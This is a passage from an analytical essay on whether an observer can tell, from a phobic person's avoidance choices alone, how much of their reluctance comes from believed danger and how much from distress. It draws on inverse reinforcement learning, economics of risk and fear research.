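The right-hand side is an average of ordinary rewards, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is. Distress of $150\,\hat{p}$ has this form, so it affects planning in the same way as adding 150 to the penalty for the feared event. Someone who assigns a bite a penalty of 100 and also suffers distress of $150\,\hat{p}$ will therefore plan exactly like someone who assigns it a penalty of 250 and feels no fear. This will be a serious problem for anyone who can observe only the person's choices.

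The two affect the person's welfare very differently, though, when the belief is false. Over 1,000 visits, the feared event happens about once, so adding 150 to its penalty adds about 150 in total. But a person who keeps believing the chance of harm is 0.10 suffers distress of 15 on every visit, which adds up to 15,000. In Molloy's model, the agent forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to a correct model of the world, so a gap like this wouldn't persist on average.

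If distress isn't proportional to the believed probability of harm, this also changes how much the person benefits from information. Suppose someone has to go in and believes there is a 10% chance they will be harmed, but an expert can first tell them for certain. If their distress is $150\,\hat{p}$, they expect a 10% chance that the news will raise it to 150 and a 90% chance that it will end it, which averages to 15, the same as their distress now. If their distress is instead 15 at any probability above zero, the average after hearing from the expert falls to 1.5. So two people who are equally frightened now could expect very different amounts of relief from the same expert.

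Fear that jumps like this is hard for planning software to handle. Molloy's guarantees apply only when a small change in belief has a limited effect on the reward. A jump at zero would break that condition, although a modeller could replace it with a very steep slope. When the condition holds, the guarantees for planning without an end date cover any amount of discounting, whereas earlier results covered only agents that discount each step by more than half.

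### Fear that doesn't follow the odds

There is considerable evidence that people's fear often doesn't match the probability of harm. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) review research in which people's emotional reactions to a risk differ from their own judgement of how serious it is. They argue that when the two differ, the emotion often determines what people do. One of their examples is phobias, and they quote the anxiety researcher David Barlow, who found that people with anxiety disorders typically know there is little or nothing to fear.

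Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments with electric shocks. Participants waited through a countdown to a possible painful shock, knowing how likely it was. Researchers measured their arousal by heart rate and skin conductance. Participants were more aroused when the shock would be stronger, but its probability made no difference unless it was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people react to a mental picture of the shock, which is much the same whether the chance is large or small.

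These are measures of the body, and a racing heart isn't the same thing as feeling afraid. But people's willingness to pay shows a similar pattern. Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or getting a brief, painful shock:

| Outcome to avoid | Payment when the chance is 1% | Payment when the chance is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

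The figures for the shock look like a fixed payment of about $7 to remove any chance of it, plus about $3 that depends on the odds. A distress term with a large fixed part would predict roughly this pattern. People could also produce it by giving small probabilities too much weight, though Loewenstein and colleagues think fear explains much of this overweighting.

A fear of this kind is harder to relieve than one proportional to the believed probability. Because the true chance of harm in the storeroom is 0.001 rather than zero, an honest expert could lower someone's belief from 0.10 only to 0.001, which might leave their fear almost unchanged. In a study by Viscusi and Magat, people would pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from an insect spray from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second cut removes twice as much risk.

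Some fear may not require a belief. Loewenstein and colleagues describe nerve pathways that carry crude sensory signals to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, without passing through the areas that do most of the thinking. When researchers electrically stimulated fear-related areas, people reported strong feelings of foreboding, and one said that somebody was chasing them. This shows that cue-driven distress is possible, but not how much of any particular person's fear of spiders works that way.

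*Risk as Feelings* also distinguishes two kinds of emotion that a single distress term combines. *Anticipated* emotions are those people expect to feel later, as when someone thinks "I'd hate every minute in there" and counts that against going in. *Anticipatory* emotions are those people feel already, such as a jolt of fear as they touch the storeroom door. In the equations above, $D$ is distress that the person foresees and weighs when deciding. But the jolt of fear could make them turn back without weighing anything, much as people slam on the brakes when a car skids.

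If so, the strength of the push may be a poor guide to how bad the visit would be. For example, the push might affect behaviour as much as a penalty of 15 would, while the fear inside would have been only 5. With the harm itself worth −100, the visit would be worth 10 − 0.1 − 5 = +4.9. An observer who took the 15 at face value would put it at −5.1. For now, we assume that the fear is as bad as the person expects.

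Observers might also tend to leave fear out when they judge other people's choices. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 on average and a typical student's at 3.16. They also thought they were more likely than a typical student to get out and walk. In an earlier study, anxious people chose more cautiously for themselves but not for somebody else.

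### Scoring outcomes and experiences

Once distress is in the model, an observer can score a visit to the storeroom without repeating the person's mistake about danger and without ignoring their fear. The rule is to score outcomes with the true probabilities and to score experiences with the beliefs that the person has while having them:

$$W(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, R_{\text{outcome}}(s') \;-\; D(\hat{p}, \text{cue})$$

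$W(a)$ is how good the action actually is for the person, and $V(a)$ is how good it looks to them. The outcome part of $W(a)$ uses $p$, because whether a spider bites doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The distress part still uses $\hat{p}$, because a person who expects a bite is frightened by that expectation, and correcting the outcome part doesn't remove this distress.

Economists have reached the same position in work on public safety. Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, argues that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than at satisfying their preferences, which sometimes means overruling those preferences. But expected welfare still depends partly on perceived risks, because they cause mental suffering. A 2008 version, *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, uses this framework to work out when to invest in reducing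 a risk and when to tax things whose harm people underestimate.

In *Fear Assessment*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2004) argues that the public's estimates of risk shouldn't determine regulation, but that regulators should count the fear behind those estimates as a cost like any other. Regulators already put a price on a day of headaches or coughing, and Adler would have them do the same for a day of fear by interviewing people about what they would pay to avoid one. They would then predict how many days of fear a regulation would prevent. A single price per day would be crude for phobias, since a day of mild worry and a day of panic would have the same price. But it would separate the price of fear from the size of the danger, as the rule requires.

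A puzzle in Portney's *Trouble in Happyville* (1992) shows why this separation matters. The 1,000 adults of an imaginary town believe a natural contaminant in their water may be causing cancer, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. Ten of the world's best risk assessors are convinced it's harmless. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents don't trust officials and are still frightened. Portney asks whether removing the contaminant would bring benefits of $1,000,000 a year, nothing, or something in between.

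By the rule above, the answer is probably in between. Removing a harmless substance prevents no cancer, so the rule excludes what residents would pay to avoid cancer but counts what they would pay to stop being afraid, as long as the treatment would calm them. If relief from fear accounted for $400 of each person's $1,000, the benefit would be $400,000 a year. The puzzle doesn't include this split, so the director has the same problem as the observer outside the storeroom.

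Applying the rule also requires knowing what the person believes during the visit, which may differ from what they believe beforehand. Loewenstein and colleagues cite evidence that frightened people judge risks more pessimistically. Someone might put the chance of harm at 0.02 before the visit and at 0.10 once they're in the room. If distress is $150\,\hat{p}$ and the feared event is worth −100, an observer who relied on the earlier estimate would value the visit at 10 − 0.1 − 3 = +6.9, when it's worth −5.1. The belief could also fall during the visit if nothing happens. If it dropped from 0.10 to 0.02 halfway through, the average distress would be 9 and the visit would be worth +0.9.

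### Four explanations of the 25

The person in the storeroom case behaves as though something worth 25 is keeping them out. Here are four ways to make up that total:

| Explanation | Believed chance of harm | Cost of the harm | Harm term | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger only | 0.10 | 250 | 25 | 0 |
| Belief-driven distress | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 150 × 0.10 = 15 |
| Cue-driven distress | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 15 |
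| Distress only | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 24.9 |

In every case, going in looks worth 10 − 25 = −15 to the person. To find its real value, the observer replaces the believed chance of harm with the true chance, 0.001, but leaves the distress unchanged.

If danger is the whole explanation, there is no distress and the real expected harm is 0.001 × 250 = 0.25. A visit is then worth 10 − 0.25 = +9.75.

With belief-driven distress, the real expected harm is only 0.1, but the person still believes that the chance is 0.10, so they suffer distress of 15. A visit is worth 10 − 0.1 − 15 = −5.1. Cue-driven distress gives the same value, because the sight of the spiders causes the same amount of fear. In both cases the person is right that a visit would be bad, but they overestimate how bad by 9.9 because they overestimate the danger.

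If distress is the whole explanation, a visit is worth 10 − 0.1 − 24.9 = −15, as the person thinks. They have no false belief to correct. They know that the spiders are harmless and that they would have a horrible time, so staying out is sensible.

So the same avoidance could leave the person 9.75 worse off each time they stay out, or 15 better off. An observer who scored everything with the person's own beliefs would get −15 in all four cases. An observer who used the true probabilities for everything, including the fear, would value a visit with belief-driven distress at +9.75 instead of −5.1.

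These figures are for a single visit on which the person's beliefs don't change. They leave out any later benefit to the person, such as making the next visit easier.

### Does distress count if it rests on a mistake?

Not everyone would accept the −5.1 for belief-driven distress. The fear exists only because the person is wrong about the spiders, so perhaps it should count for less, or not at all.

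This objection draws on a respectable view of welfare, on which what is good for people is what they would want if they were well informed. Someone who mistakes a glass of poison for water wants to drink it, but drinking it would be terrible for them. What they would want if they knew what was in the glass is a much better guide to what is good for them. The evaluation rule already treats danger this way, by counting the chance of harm as 0.001 whatever the person thinks.

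But the view can give two answers about the storeroom, depending on who is going in. If the informed person is choosing for themselves, they would go in, because they would be calm and the visit would be worth +9.75. If they are choosing for the person who still expects a bite, they would know that this person would be terrified, and if they cared about them, they would tell them to stay out until their belief had changed. The second version seems the right one for judging a visit today, and it supports the −5.1.

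Views that base welfare on experience imply the same result more directly. A child's nightmare about a monster is bad for the child while it lasts, even though the monster doesn't exist, and the parents still comfort the child. Fear in the storeroom is likewise unpleasant because of how it feels, and the false belief behind it doesn't make it any milder.

The two views sometimes disagree. A person might decide, after learning the facts and thinking it over, that they don't want their fear to stand in their way, and that they would accept a frightening ten minutes to get their own drill back. Suppose they now give the fear a weight of 8 instead of 15. On an informed-preference view, the visit could then be worth 10 − 0.1 − 8 = +1.9, while on a view based on how bad the fear feels at the time, it would still be worth −5.1. This disagreement is a good reason for an observer to ask people how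 much weight they want their fear to have, but not to assume that the answer is zero.

A view that counts only experience would justify some deception. The director in Happyville could install a cheap machine that does nothing and tell the residents that it cleans the water. If they believed it, their fear would end. The residents would probably object if they found out, and an informed-preference view can explain why their objection matters. The rule for scoring a visit doesn't determine whether a lie is acceptable.

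Some of the resistance to counting unfounded fear may be about who should pay for it. Portney also asks his readers to imagine that a company had put the harmless contaminant in the water, and asks whether they would then support damages of $1,000,000 a year against it. A reader could accept that the residents are suffering and still say no, because it might be unfair to make a company pay for fears that the evidence doesn't support.

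The objection is right that a mistaken fear may be avoidable. That affects what would be good for the person after someone has corrected their belief, but not what going in costs them now:

| Explanation | Value of a visit now | Value once they believe the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Danger only | +9.75 | +9.75 |
| Belief-driven distress | −5.1 | +9.75 |
| Cue-driven distress | −5.1 | −5.1 |
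| Distress only | −15 | −15 |

If imagined danger is the whole explanation, learning the truth doesn't change the value of a visit, but it makes the person want to visit. With belief-driven distress, learning the truth raises the visit's value by 14.85 because it removes almost all of the fear. With cue-driven distress, learning the truth doesn't raise the visit's value, and if that distress is the whole explanation, the person already knew the truth.

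The right-hand column also assumes that the person believes what they hear. The people of Happyville heard the truth many times from someone who explained it well, and their feelings didn't change. Someone with belief-driven distress who listens to an expert but still expects a bite would lose 5.1 by going in, the same as before the conversation.

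## What choices alone cannot settle

An observer who has only watched the person choose can't tell which of the four explanations is right. All four make going in look worth −15, so they all predict the person will go in 4.7% of the time. Explanations that predict the same observations are called *observationally equivalent*.

Suppose the observer has seen the person face the storeroom door $n$ times and go in $m$ times. Under each of the four explanations, the probability of that record is:

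$$P(\text{record} \mid \text{explanation}) = 0.047^{\,m} \times 0.953^{\,n-m}$$

This number is the same in all four cases, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule. The observer should therefore end with the same probability for each explanation that they started with.

This matters because the right action depends on which explanation is true. An observer who starts by giving each explanation a probability of 25% will put the average value of a visit at −3.9 and leave the person alone. Another, who starts with 70% on the danger-only explanation and 10% on each of the others, will put it at +4.3 and encourage the person to go in. Watching ten thousand more choices would give neither observer a reason to change their mind.

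The choices do fix a total. If $H$ is how bad the feared event would be and $D$ is the distress, then:

$$\hat{p}H + D = 25$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, and varying the benefit of a visit wouldn't add a useful second equation. If the tools were worth 20 instead of 10, a visit would be worth −5 under all four explanations, and the person would go in 27% of the time.

Choices generally provide fewer equations than there are unknowns. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in a standard model of choice over time, which include the rewards, the beliefs about what each action leads to and the discount rate. With ten situations and two actions, there are 211 unknowns, but a complete record of behaviour provides only ten numbers from which to work them out.

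### When dread is proportional to danger

Waiting for the person's beliefs to change would help the observer detect cue-driven distress. If the person lowered their estimate of the chance of harm from 0.10 to 0.02, the distress would stay fixed at 15, so a visit would look worth −7 and they would go in 20% of the time. If danger were the whole explanation, the same change would make a visit look worth +5, and they would go in 73% of the time.

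But it wouldn't help to separate danger only from belief-driven distress. If danger is the whole explanation, the feared event is worth −250, and going in looks worth:

$$V(\text{enter}) = 10 - 250\,\hat{p}$$

With belief-driven distress, the feared event is worth −100 and the fear costs $150\,\hat{p}$:

$$V(\text{enter}) = 10 - 100\,\hat{p} - 150\,\hat{p} = 10 - 250\,\hat{p}$$

The two formulas are identical, so the explanations predict the same choices whatever the person believes. They still disagree about what a visit is really worth:

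| Believed chance of harm | How often the person goes in, on either explanation | Real value if danger only | Real value if belief-driven distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.7% | +9.75 | −5.1 |
| 0.04 | 50% | +9.75 | +3.9 |
| 0.02 | 73% | +9.75 | +6.9 |
| 0.001 | 88% | +9.75 | +9.75 |

More generally, let distress be $k\,\hat{p}$. The choices show that $H + k = 250$, but every split of the 250 fits them equally well. Putting $H = 250 - k$ into the rule for scoring a visit gives:

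$$W(\text{enter}) = 10 - 250\,p - k\,(\hat{p} - p)$$

The disagreement comes entirely from the last term, which is zero when the person's belief is true and otherwise grows in proportion to how far they overestimate the danger. At a believed chance of 0.10, the real value of a visit could be anything from +9.75 (if $k$ is 0) to −15 (if $k$ is 250). A method that assumes accurate beliefs can therefore ignore the split without harm as long as that assumption holds. It may not hold for someone with a phobia, and the split could then determine whether a visit does them good.

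The result applies to long plans as well as single visits, because the equivalence that Molloy points out also holds for them, even when they include looking for information along the way. But the result requires that danger and dread can't be separated. Someone who would pay for a tablet that calmed them without making the room any safer would show that they mind the fear itself.

### When it isn't proportional

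If distress rises with the believed chance of harm but not in proportion to it, a person may reveal this by seeking or avoiding news. The clearest case is news they can't use. Suppose a pipe has burst in the storeroom, so the person has to go in whatever they hear. They put the chance of harm at 0.10. A neighbour who has just been inside offers to describe what the spiders are doing, and the person thinks the description is equally likely to lower their estimate to 0.05 or raise it to 0.15.

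Their expected harm averages out the same either way, so someone with no distress has no reason to care whether they hear the description. The same goes for someone whose distress is proportional to their belief. Here are two other possibilities, with invented curves that both give a distress of 15 at the current belief:

| How distress rises with the believed chance of harm | After good news | After bad news | Average after hearing |
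|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 7.5 | 22.5 | 15 |
| Steeply at first, then levelling off | 10.6 | 18.4 | 14.5 |
| Slowly at first, then more and more steeply | 3.75 | 33.75 | 18.75 |

The person whose distress levels off would give up a little to hear the neighbour, while the person whose distress rises more and more steeply would give up as much as 3.75 to avoid hearing. An observer who saw either choice would have some evidence that beliefs affect the person directly, as well as through what they expect to happen.

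It would be weak evidence, though. People are sometimes curious about things they can't change, and someone who overweights small probabilities could also like or dislike useless news without feeling any dread. Indifference would be even harder to interpret, because someone whose terror was exactly proportional to the danger would care no more about the neighbour's description than someone who felt nothing.

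### Beliefs, stakes and habits

Economists have known about a related problem for decades. They call utility *state-dependent* when the value of something, such as an extra $100, depends on how the world turns out. Jacques Drèze and Edi Karni, among others, have studied what this means for measuring beliefs. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, Tsakas (2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed by an illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers a policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it.

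If the observer assumes that money is worth the same to her either way, he will infer from her offer that she thinks there is a 90% chance of recovery. But she offers so little because she would get much less out of the money if the patient were still paralysed. To infer her true belief from her offer, the observer would have to know that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if the patient recovers.

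The algebra is the same as in the storeroom. Expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, so an observer can replace the person's belief $\hat{p}$ with almost any other belief $\hat{q}$ and rescale the utilities to compensate:

$$\hat{p}(s)\,U(s) = \hat{q}(s) \times \left[\frac{\hat{p}(s)}{\hat{q}(s)}\,U(s)\right]$$

The person's choices stay the same because none of the products changes, as long as the new belief doesn't rule out anything the person thinks possible. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of choice assumed that this difficulty doesn't arise, admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

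Some theorists have replied that this isn't a problem, because every version predicts the same choices. Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting those choices. For example, the husband's employer might want to renew his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and would make a bad mistake by relying on the 90%. This answer applies even more strongly to someone deciding whether to send a frightened person into a storeroom.

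The proposed solutions all use more than ordinary choices about the uncertain event. Drèze looked at cases where people can influence the outcome, and Karni and others at choices under hypothetical probabilities. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) uses questions about a related matter in which the person has no further stake. In the storeroom problem, even a perfect solution would let the observer learn only that the person puts the chance of harm at 0.10, and so that $H + k = 250$ if no distress comes from the cue. The observer still wouldn't know how much of the 250 is dread.

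A newer result casts doubt on the total of 25 as well. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that people make between two AI-written answers, which developers use to train AI models. In the model, people may overlook differences that matter to them, and may lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to its value:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first option})}{P(\text{second option})} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

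Here $\Delta$ is how much better the first option is by the person's own considered standards, $\beta$ is how much attention they pay to the difference, and $\eta$ is their default leaning. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. More data of the same kind can't help, because the probability of each choice depends only on the combined number on the right.

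In the storeroom, the default could be a habit of walking past the door. The person's choices give a combined number of about −3, which the observer has so far explained with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a visit that looks worth −15. But the same number would result if the visit looked worth the full +10 and the person had a default of −5, since $-5 + 0.2 \times 10 = -3$. That person would have a strong habit, but no exaggerated belief and no fear. The figure of 25 therefore depends on assuming that habit has no effect.

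Xing also found that response times can carry information that choices lack. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried almost no information about how much closer one bar was (0.0001 bits). Each response time carried 0.035 bits, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. That is still very little, and judging angles is very different from having a phobia. Hesitation at the storeroom door might show that the decision was close, but not whether danger or dread made it close.

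### Any values can fit any behaviour

So far the observer has assumed that the person usually does what they think best. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

A poker game illustrates the difficulty of inferring preferences from choices alone. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been playing with great confidence, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her action is the same in both cases, even though her rewards are exact opposites and her beliefs differ.

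The formal argument describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner*, which turns those rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's false beliefs, biases and lapses. It assumes the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching them in more situations adds nothing. The observer must then find the planner and the reward function behind this behaviour.

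The first theorem is that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given those rewards. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. An assistant that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee good results. Whatever it does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

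A natural reply is that such planners are absurd, and that the observer should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplicity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and show in three steps that this preference doesn't remove the absurd ones:

1. Any explanation that fits the behaviour also contains it, because running the planner on the rewards reproduces it. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
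2. Some absurd explanations need hardly anything more than that program. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that they value doing exactly what they do, and nothing else. A third is that they hate doing exactly what they do, and always choose whatever they hate most.
3. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation could be.

A further result is that if all the rewards in a sensible explanation are reversed, and the planner aims for the worst outcome instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. In the storeroom, someone for whom a visit is worth +15 but whose sensitivity is −0.2 would also go in 4.7% of the time.

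A weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The results hold only for languages that can express basic operations briefly, such as adding a minus sign, but this seems a mild requirement. The claim that sensible explanations are *more* complex than absurd ones is less well supported, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account would have to specify the exact size of every human bias, and that people disagree with one another, and with themselves on different days, about what is rational. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture.

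They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that can't be inferred from observation alone. They don't regard the problem as hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions.

Assuming that the person tends to choose what they think is better rules out the reversed explanation, but it doesn't separate the four explanations of the 25, which all make that assumption already. Preferring the simplest explanation would make matters worse. It would favour the danger-only explanation, which needs no distress term, and under which sending the person in looks most beneficial.

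### Which facts would settle the rewards

Researchers usually avoid the problem by treating part of the answer as known. If they know the rewards, they can infer beliefs, as in the tennis study that Rawat and Rust describe. But in the storeroom example, the known rewards would have to include the fear.

If the observer knows the beliefs instead, they can try to infer the rewards, but a single setting isn't enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study softmax choice over many steps. They prove that the observer can pick any numbers at all for $v(s)$, the overall value of being in each situation, and find rewards that fit both those numbers and the behaviour:

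$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln P(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Choices alone cannot settle what a person prefers, because an action can be attractive for its own sake or for where it leads. Someone who often walks through the garden may like the garden or the café on the other side. With ten situations and three actions, there are 30 rewards to infer, but the behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers.

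Observing the person in a second setting where their rewards are the same can solve this. If the garden path no longer leads to the café and the person still takes it, they probably like the garden. Cao and colleagues prove that two settings are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, provided that actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two settings or the person discounts the future differently in each. The constant never affects a choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for "sufficiently different", using a matrix built from the two settings. When two settings only just pass, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

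Another solution is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this identifies all the other rewards, and calls it a normalization that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust are warier, because if the fixed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still get the other rewards wrong. Their caution applies to the storeroom example, which assumes that staying out is worth 0. If the person actually lies awake at home worrying about the spiders, and this makes staying out worth −5, then the same behaviour implies that going in looks worth −20 to them and the deterrent is 30.

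Now suppose that the observer has everything the two-settings approach asks for. There are two storerooms, and the observer knows that the person puts the chance of harm at 0.10 in one and 0.02 in the other. They go into the first 4.7% of the time and the second 73% of the time, so visits look worth −15 and +5. Writing $F$ for any fixed deterrent and $M$ for the penalty that grows with the believed chance of harm, the observer has two equations:

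$$10 - F - 0.10\,M = -15, \qquad 10 - F - 0.02\,M = 5$$

The only solution is $F = 0$ and $M = 250$. This rules out cue-driven distress, which would have produced a fixed deterrent of 15. But $M$ is the sum $H + k$, so the danger-only and belief-driven distress explanations both remain possible.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cao and colleagues, which applies to rewards that depend only on the situation and the action. The danger-only explanation is the one explanation of that kind that fits. An observer who relied on the theorem would therefore conclude that a bite is worth −250, and would be badly wrong about anyone whose fear depended on their beliefs.

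Economists who study competing firms sometimes try to infer biased beliefs and payoffs together. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes one such study, which found significant evidence that Burger King held biased beliefs. Assuming unbiased beliefs would have made competition look less important than it was. The method relied on reliable estimates of a few of the beliefs and on an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some factor has no direct effect on part of the model. In the storeroom case, a natural exclusion restriction would need a factor that changed how dangerous the spiders seemed without changing how unpleasant a visit would be. No such factor can exist if the distress comes from the belief, because making the spiders seem less dangerous also makes the visit less frightening.

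### The assumption that this case needs

To divide the 250 between harm and dread, the observer needs evidence besides the avoidance, and an assumption that links this evidence to only one of the two. The observer might assume that a spider bite is about as bad for this person as a similar injury the person doesn't dread, such as a scratch from a bramble. If the person's other choices imply a value of −100 for such an injury, the remaining 150 is dread. Or the observer might assume that the person's reports of fear roughly match how frightened they are.

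Either assumption could be false. The person may find a spider bite far more disgusting than a scratch of the same size, and then the comparison would count part of the harm as dread. They may also exaggerate their fear, or play it down out of embarrassment. These are questions of fact that other evidence can help answer, though the person's avoidance of spiders can't.

The observer also has to assume that fear is bad for the person even when it rests on a mistake. This is a moral judgement that no measurement can supply. Once the observer has made it, the remaining task is to find out what people with phobias expect to happen, and how much they dread the spider itself rather than their own fear.

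## What fearful people believe and what they dread

According to the most influential psychological account of phobias, people avoid spiders because they believe spiders will harm them. Cognitive behavioural therapy, the dominant treatment, builds on this idea. Therapists help patients question and test these beliefs, and expect the fear to fade once the beliefs change. *Fighting against fear* (Elsey, 2020) quotes the designers of a virtual-reality treatment, who told people with a fear of heights that we are afraid "because we think something bad is going to happen".

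If this is right, most of the 25 in the storeroom case comes from a false belief, either through the harm term or through the distress the belief causes.

People with phobias express false beliefs about danger. In studies that Elsey reviews, some patients thought that a spider might hide and come back ten times as large, and some people with a fear of flying thought their plane would probably crash five minutes after takeoff. Anyone who really believed that would be right to stay off the plane. But facts should also easily reassure such a person, and Elsey observes that facts about crashes or house spiders rarely console frightened patients. The suggestion that they believe such things even frustrates some of them.

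### Knowing that the fear is excessive

Most people with phobias seem to know their fear is out of proportion. Elsey cites an estimate by Zimmerman and colleagues (2010) that only a small minority lack this insight. Elsey explains that DSM-5 stopped requiring this insight for a diagnosis because clinicians had met some patients who were convinced their fears were reasonable.

Insight is weaker evidence about beliefs than it seems, because someone can sincerely call their fear excessive and still put the chance of a bite at 0.10. Insight is also less common among fearful adults in general than among those diagnosed under the old criteria, which excluded adults who lacked it.

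Some cognitive therapists, including Aaron Beck, have suggested that people lose their insight when they get close to what they fear. Someone might know at the kitchen table that the spiders in the storeroom are harmless, but stop believing it at the storeroom door. This can't be the whole explanation, because people with phobias also report exaggerated expectations of harm when the feared thing is nowhere near them.

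The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers a different explanation, which distinguishes a belief from an *alief*, an automatic, emotional response to how something seems. An alief can persist alongside a belief that contradicts it. A visitor to a glass bridge may believe, on good evidence, that the glass will hold, and still shrink back from the edge. The alief combines an impression (it's a long way down), a feeling (fear) and an urge (get off). Some philosophers doubt that aliefs are a separate kind of mental state, but the storeroom case requires only that what frightens people can differ from what they would sincerely assert.

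This is a problem for the models of false belief, which give each person a single probability $\hat{p}$ that guides their choices, determines their belief-driven distress and changes with new evidence. If Gendler is right, these roles may require two numbers. A person's alief might work like a believed chance of 0.10, which keeps them out of the storeroom and frightens them when they go in, while their considered belief is 0.001. Telling them the truth would then change nothing, because they already accept it, and a visit would still be worth −5.1. They would respond to information just like someone with cue-driven distress.

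### What people will bet on

*Reality Cheque* (Gangadien, Schrijver and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 49, 47 and 75 participants, that compared fearful people with people who had little fear. Participants rated how likely various feared outcomes were in an encounter. They also placed bets that paid out according to what happened, which gave them a financial reason to say what they really expected.

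The fearful participants gave much higher probabilities than the others, but the two groups' bets were much more similar. In the first two experiments, the groups' bets differed far less consistently than their ratings, even close to the threat. In the third, participants couldn't base their bets on earlier ratings, and the difference in bets disappeared. The two groups also bet similarly on a neutral task, so unusual betting habits among fearful people don't seem to explain the result.

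Elsey's thesis contains an earlier version of this work, with different samples, and describes the procedure in detail. In two of the thesis experiments, researchers told women that they would soon step barefoot into an enclosure with a large spider and touch it with a brush. Each woman rated five outcomes, such as the spider running onto her feet. She then divided €100 between two bets, one that the outcome she thought most likely would happen and one that it wouldn't, knowing that one participant would win the amount she had put on the correct bet. Some women did this in another room, some next to the spider, which was under a transparent cover, and some in both places. The researchers never made anyone touch the spider.

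In this earlier version, the fearful women's probability ratings were more closely related to their emotions than to their bets. Elsey measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree perfectly. Among fearful women next to the spider, tau was 0.45 between probability ratings and how scared they felt, and 0.15 between probability ratings and bets.

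Another experiment in the thesis used questionnaires with 145 students, who feared spiders, heights or needles, or had little fear. They first rated what would happen to them in an imagined encounter. They then predicted what would happen to 50 phobic patients in a treatment study, with a €50 prize for accuracy. These are the median answers about spiders in the thesis version, in per cent:

| Event | Fearful students, about themselves | Unafraid students, about themselves | Fearful students, about patients | Unafraid students, about patients |
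|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spider jumps on them | 40.5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| The spider bites them | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It feels absolutely terrible | 70.5 | 0 | 87 | 93 |

The fearful students might have thought that spiders were more likely to jump on them than on other people, so the later experiments asked about the participant's own encounter.

Whether an observer uses ratings or bets greatly changes what they should conclude. Suppose a person fears that a spider in the storeroom will jump on them, which would be worth −50 to them. They rate the probability at 0.40 but bet as though it were 0.06. The rating gives an expected harm of 20 and leaves 5 for distress, so a visit is really worth about +5. The bet gives an expected harm of 3 and leaves 22 for distress, so a visit is worth about −12.

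The bet isn't necessarily right just because money was at stake. If an alief keeps the person out of the storeroom, the higher number may explain their behaviour better, even though they wouldn't stand by it. But that number may not be a probability. Elsey suggests that people may report a strong sense of danger rather than a considered estimate, and the close match between ratings and fear supports this. An observer who treated such a rating as a belief would count distress as expected harm.

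The payment rule in the thesis version also makes the bets hard to interpret. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a jump, and wants to win as much as possible on average, should put all €100 on no jump. That wins €60 on average, while splitting the money 40 to 60 wins €52. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should make the same bet. So two groups could bet alike despite very different beliefs, and showing that they have the same betting habits wouldn't rule this out. However, among unafraid women away from the spider, tau between ratings and bets was 0.53, which suggests that many of them sized their bets to match their beliefs.

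### Is the feeling worse than the danger?

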